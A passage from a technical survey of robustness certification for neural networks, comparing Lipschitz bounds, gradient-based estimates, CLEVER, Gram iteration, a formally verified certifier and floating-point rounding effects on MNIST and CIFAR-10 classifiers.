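where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm and o(ε) stands for an error that shrinks faster than ε. For p = ∞, the factor after ε is the average gradient length, and for p = 2 it is the root mean square. Bai and colleagues take the formula from an earlier sensitivity analysis and use it to build their distributional attacks. It needs a Lipschitz loss but no bound on the second derivative, and it takes only one gradient per data point.

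The formula doesn't indicate how small ε must be for the estimate to be accurate. In the earlier logistic regression, with weights of dual norm 5 and 99% confidence at every point, each gradient has length 0.05. At a budget of 0.02 per input, the formula gives a rise of 0.00100 and the true rise is 0.00105. At a budget of 0.2, it gives 0.010 and the true rise is 0.017. For p = 2 and the same budget of 0.2, the true rise is more than five times the formula's value. For a convex loss on unbounded data, the formula without its error term is always a lower bound on the worst-case risk, because a convex function never falls below its tangent.

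On the tent-shaped network, the gradient at the data is zero, so the formula predicts no rise. For p = 2, the true rise is 0.259ε² for budgets up to 6. This shrinks faster than ε, so the formula is correct in the limit, but at a budget of 1 it misses the entire rise of 0.259. For p = 1, the true rise is 1.55ε, so the formula fails even in the limit, because the ratio of rise to budget stays at 1.55 however small the budget gets. The two cases differ because an adversary with budget ε can move at most a share (ε/6)^p of the probability to the peak, and this share shrinks in proportion to ε at p = 1 and faster than ε at any larger p.

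Bai and colleagues also turn the formula into an estimate of accuracy under attack. Let W be the average loss on misclassified images, V the average loss on all images, and V(ε) the worst-case risk. For small ε, they show that

$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}}\ \ge\ \frac{W-V(\varepsilon)}{W-V}+o(\varepsilon).$$

When an attack causes a correctly classified image to be misclassified, the image's loss rises from a typical value for correct classifications to about W, so a limited rise in average loss can account for only a limited number of errors. For example, if W is 2, V is 0.5 and the gradient formula puts V(ε) at 0.65, the network keeps about 90% of its accuracy. The derivation assumes that attacks within the budget rarely succeed, which is close to assuming that the network is robust.

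Bai and colleagues computed the estimate for a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255 in 0.52 seconds on a small residual network, while AutoAttack took 197 seconds. On the largest architecture, the times were 1.46 and 2,369 seconds. They tested the estimate on 60 networks from RobustBench and found it reliable at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 8/255, however, the supposed lower bound was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, so it isn't a valid lower bound for them.

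Bai and colleagues call their bounds "asymptotically certified" and acknowledge that they have no theory for the range of budgets where the bounds hold, so the bounds are estimates in the sense used here.

### Constants sampled from gradients

The largest gradient norm found at random points near an input is only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, so dividing the margin by it may give too large a radius. On one set of small networks, Jordan and Dimakis found that this estimate was on average 42% below the true constant. An estimate that low gives a radius 1.7 times as large as the true constant would give.

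CLEVER, a method from 2018, tries to correct the shortfall with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the method works as follows:

1. Sample points in a ball around the input and compute the gradient norm of the predicted class's lead over a rival class.
2. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a family of distributions with a highest possible value, to the largest norms.
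3. Take the highest possible value of the fitted distribution as the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the lead by this constant, and take the smallest result over all rival classes as the radius.

The fitted value can be above or below the true constant. It depends on the samples, and they may contain no trace of the steepest region. Suppose an input has 100 dimensions and the score of a binary classifier is

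$$F(x)=1-x_1-19\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac12).$$

At x = 0 the score is 1. Within distance 1, the gradient has length 1 wherever x₁ is below ½ and length 20 elsewhere. Only about one random point in 26 million from this ball has x₁ above ½, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its equator. A million samples would miss the steep region 96% of the time. All the sampled gradients would then have length 1, and no statistical fit to them could reveal a steeper one. The estimated radius would be 1, but the decision boundary is only 0.525 away, and an attacker can reach it in a straight line by following the gradient.

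Luo and colleagues conclude that CLEVER scales well and often gives tight estimates, but does not provide formal certificates. A low CLEVER score is therefore a useful warning, but a high score does not prove that a network is robust.

Sampling can support a guarantee when the unknown quantity is an average instead of a maximum. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. The probability of that class is an average over the noise, so a finite sample can bound it with a known level of confidence. This bound gives a certified radius for the majority vote, but not for the original network. Brau and colleagues point out that every prediction takes a lot of computation and that the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

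### Power iteration and Gram iteration

A layer-product certificate is valid in theory, but using it requires computing the spectral norm of every layer. The usual method, power iteration, starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, which turns it towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, which is the stretch of an actual vector and so cannot exceed the true norm. Luo and colleagues call it an upper-bound estimate of the spectral norm, but it is a lower bound.

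Power iteration converges slowly when a matrix's two largest singular values are close, because the error shrinks as a power of their ratio. Suppose W is diag(1, 0.9) and the starting vector is (0.1, 0.995). After ten steps, the estimated norm is 0.942, while the true norm is 1. If ten layers each had this error, the product of the estimates would be 0.55 times the true product, and every radius computed from it would be 1.8 times the correct value.

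Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares each singular value, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and takes the $2^n$-th root. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound for every n, and stopping early only makes it looser. For diag(1, 0.9), whose spectral norm is 1, the bounds for n = 0 to 3 are 1.345, 1.134, 1.046 and 1.011.

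*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier built around Gram iteration and written in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks a program against a mathematical specification. The paper also explains the errors in GloRo's reference code mentioned in an earlier section. To avoid division by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length in each step of power iteration, which made the computed norm far too small for a layer with small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this error by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function unchanged. They then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the MNIST test images that the code had certified at radius 1.58. A second bug certified any output whose logits were all equal, at any radius,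 even though the input then lies exactly on a decision boundary.

The verified certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them off after 16 decimal places at each step of Gram iteration and adds a bound on what it cut off. It also rounds square roots upwards. The proof takes a few standard facts about norms as axioms and covers dense ReLU networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues applied the certifier to three networks trained with the GloRo method:

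| Data | Radius | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Time to bound the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Verification lowers the share of images certified by at most 0.30 percentage points compared with GloRo's own code on the same networks. Once the constant is calculated, each image takes about 8 milliseconds. On MNIST, attacks failed to change the prediction for 97.46% of the images, so the certificate misses at most 1.72 percentage points of true robustness. The layer product can therefore be nearly tight for a network trained against it. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker than LipNeXt's 81.7% at the same radius, and Tobler and colleagues suggest that dense ReLU networks may lack the capacity for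 this task.

### Rounding in the network itself

The 2025 proof assumes exact real-number arithmetic. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so a certified prediction can change if rounding shifts the logits enough. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the Lipschitz certificate is loose enough to hold despite these errors.

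A certified distance is not always a guarantee, because rounding errors can make it wrong. For all three networks, Murray found certified inputs whose predicted class changes within the certified distance. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, these distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, they reached 9 × 10⁻³. At the standard radii, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for any of the networks. Rounding errors there are tiny, and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

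Someone who controls the weights can remove this protection. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. With real numbers, the two changes cancel almost completely, and the layer-product bound doesn't depend on biases. But in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the signal. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images).

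A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are almost identical, so the network as executed has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the ideal network and adds a separate allowance D for rounding. The prediction is certified only if

$$\text{margin}>L\varepsilon+D,$$

where L is the constant of the margin and D covers the rounding error at the input and at every other point within distance ε. The method also rules out overflow, which occurs when a number becomes too large for the format. If D is too pessimistic, measurements from a 64-bit run of the network can tighten it before deployment.

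The new certifier runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven bound on the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions. It rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted, and it lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where the 64-bit measurements recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that Murray used in the experiments is unverified. The theory doesn't yet cover activations such as sigmoid and tanh, whose computation involves rounding.

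### The bounds compared

The table assumes that the software is correct and that rounding errors are negligible or accounted for.

| Method | What it bounds | Valid? | When it is tight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate with a proven constant | Worst-case risk at every order p; with the margin, also the certified radius | Yes | For the risk at p = 1, if the steepest slope continues to infinity, as for convex losses on unbounded data | Very low for the layer product; NP-hard in general for the exact constant |
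| Local Lipschitz bound | Distance within which one input keeps its predicted class | Yes, up to the edge of the region it covers | If the lead over the nearest rival falls at the maximum local rate all the way to the boundary | A new calculation for every input |
| Dual bound | Worst-case risk at a chosen finite p | Yes, if the inner maximum is exact or too high | At the best λ, with exact inner maxima | One maximisation per data point; easy for smooth losses and large λ, NP-hard in general for ReLU networks |
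| Concave certificate | Worst-case risk at a chosen p | Yes, if the growth functions are exact or too high | For finite p, if all data points share one growth function | Often intractable for networks; layer-by-layer scores are cheap but looser |
| Gradient formula | Nothing; it approximates the worst-case risk for p above 1 | No | Accurate as the budget shrinks to zero | One gradient per data point |
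| Sampled constant, including CLEVER | Nothing above; the largest sampled gradient is a lower bound on the local constant | No, the radius may be too large | Accurate if random points reach the steepest region | Many gradients per input |
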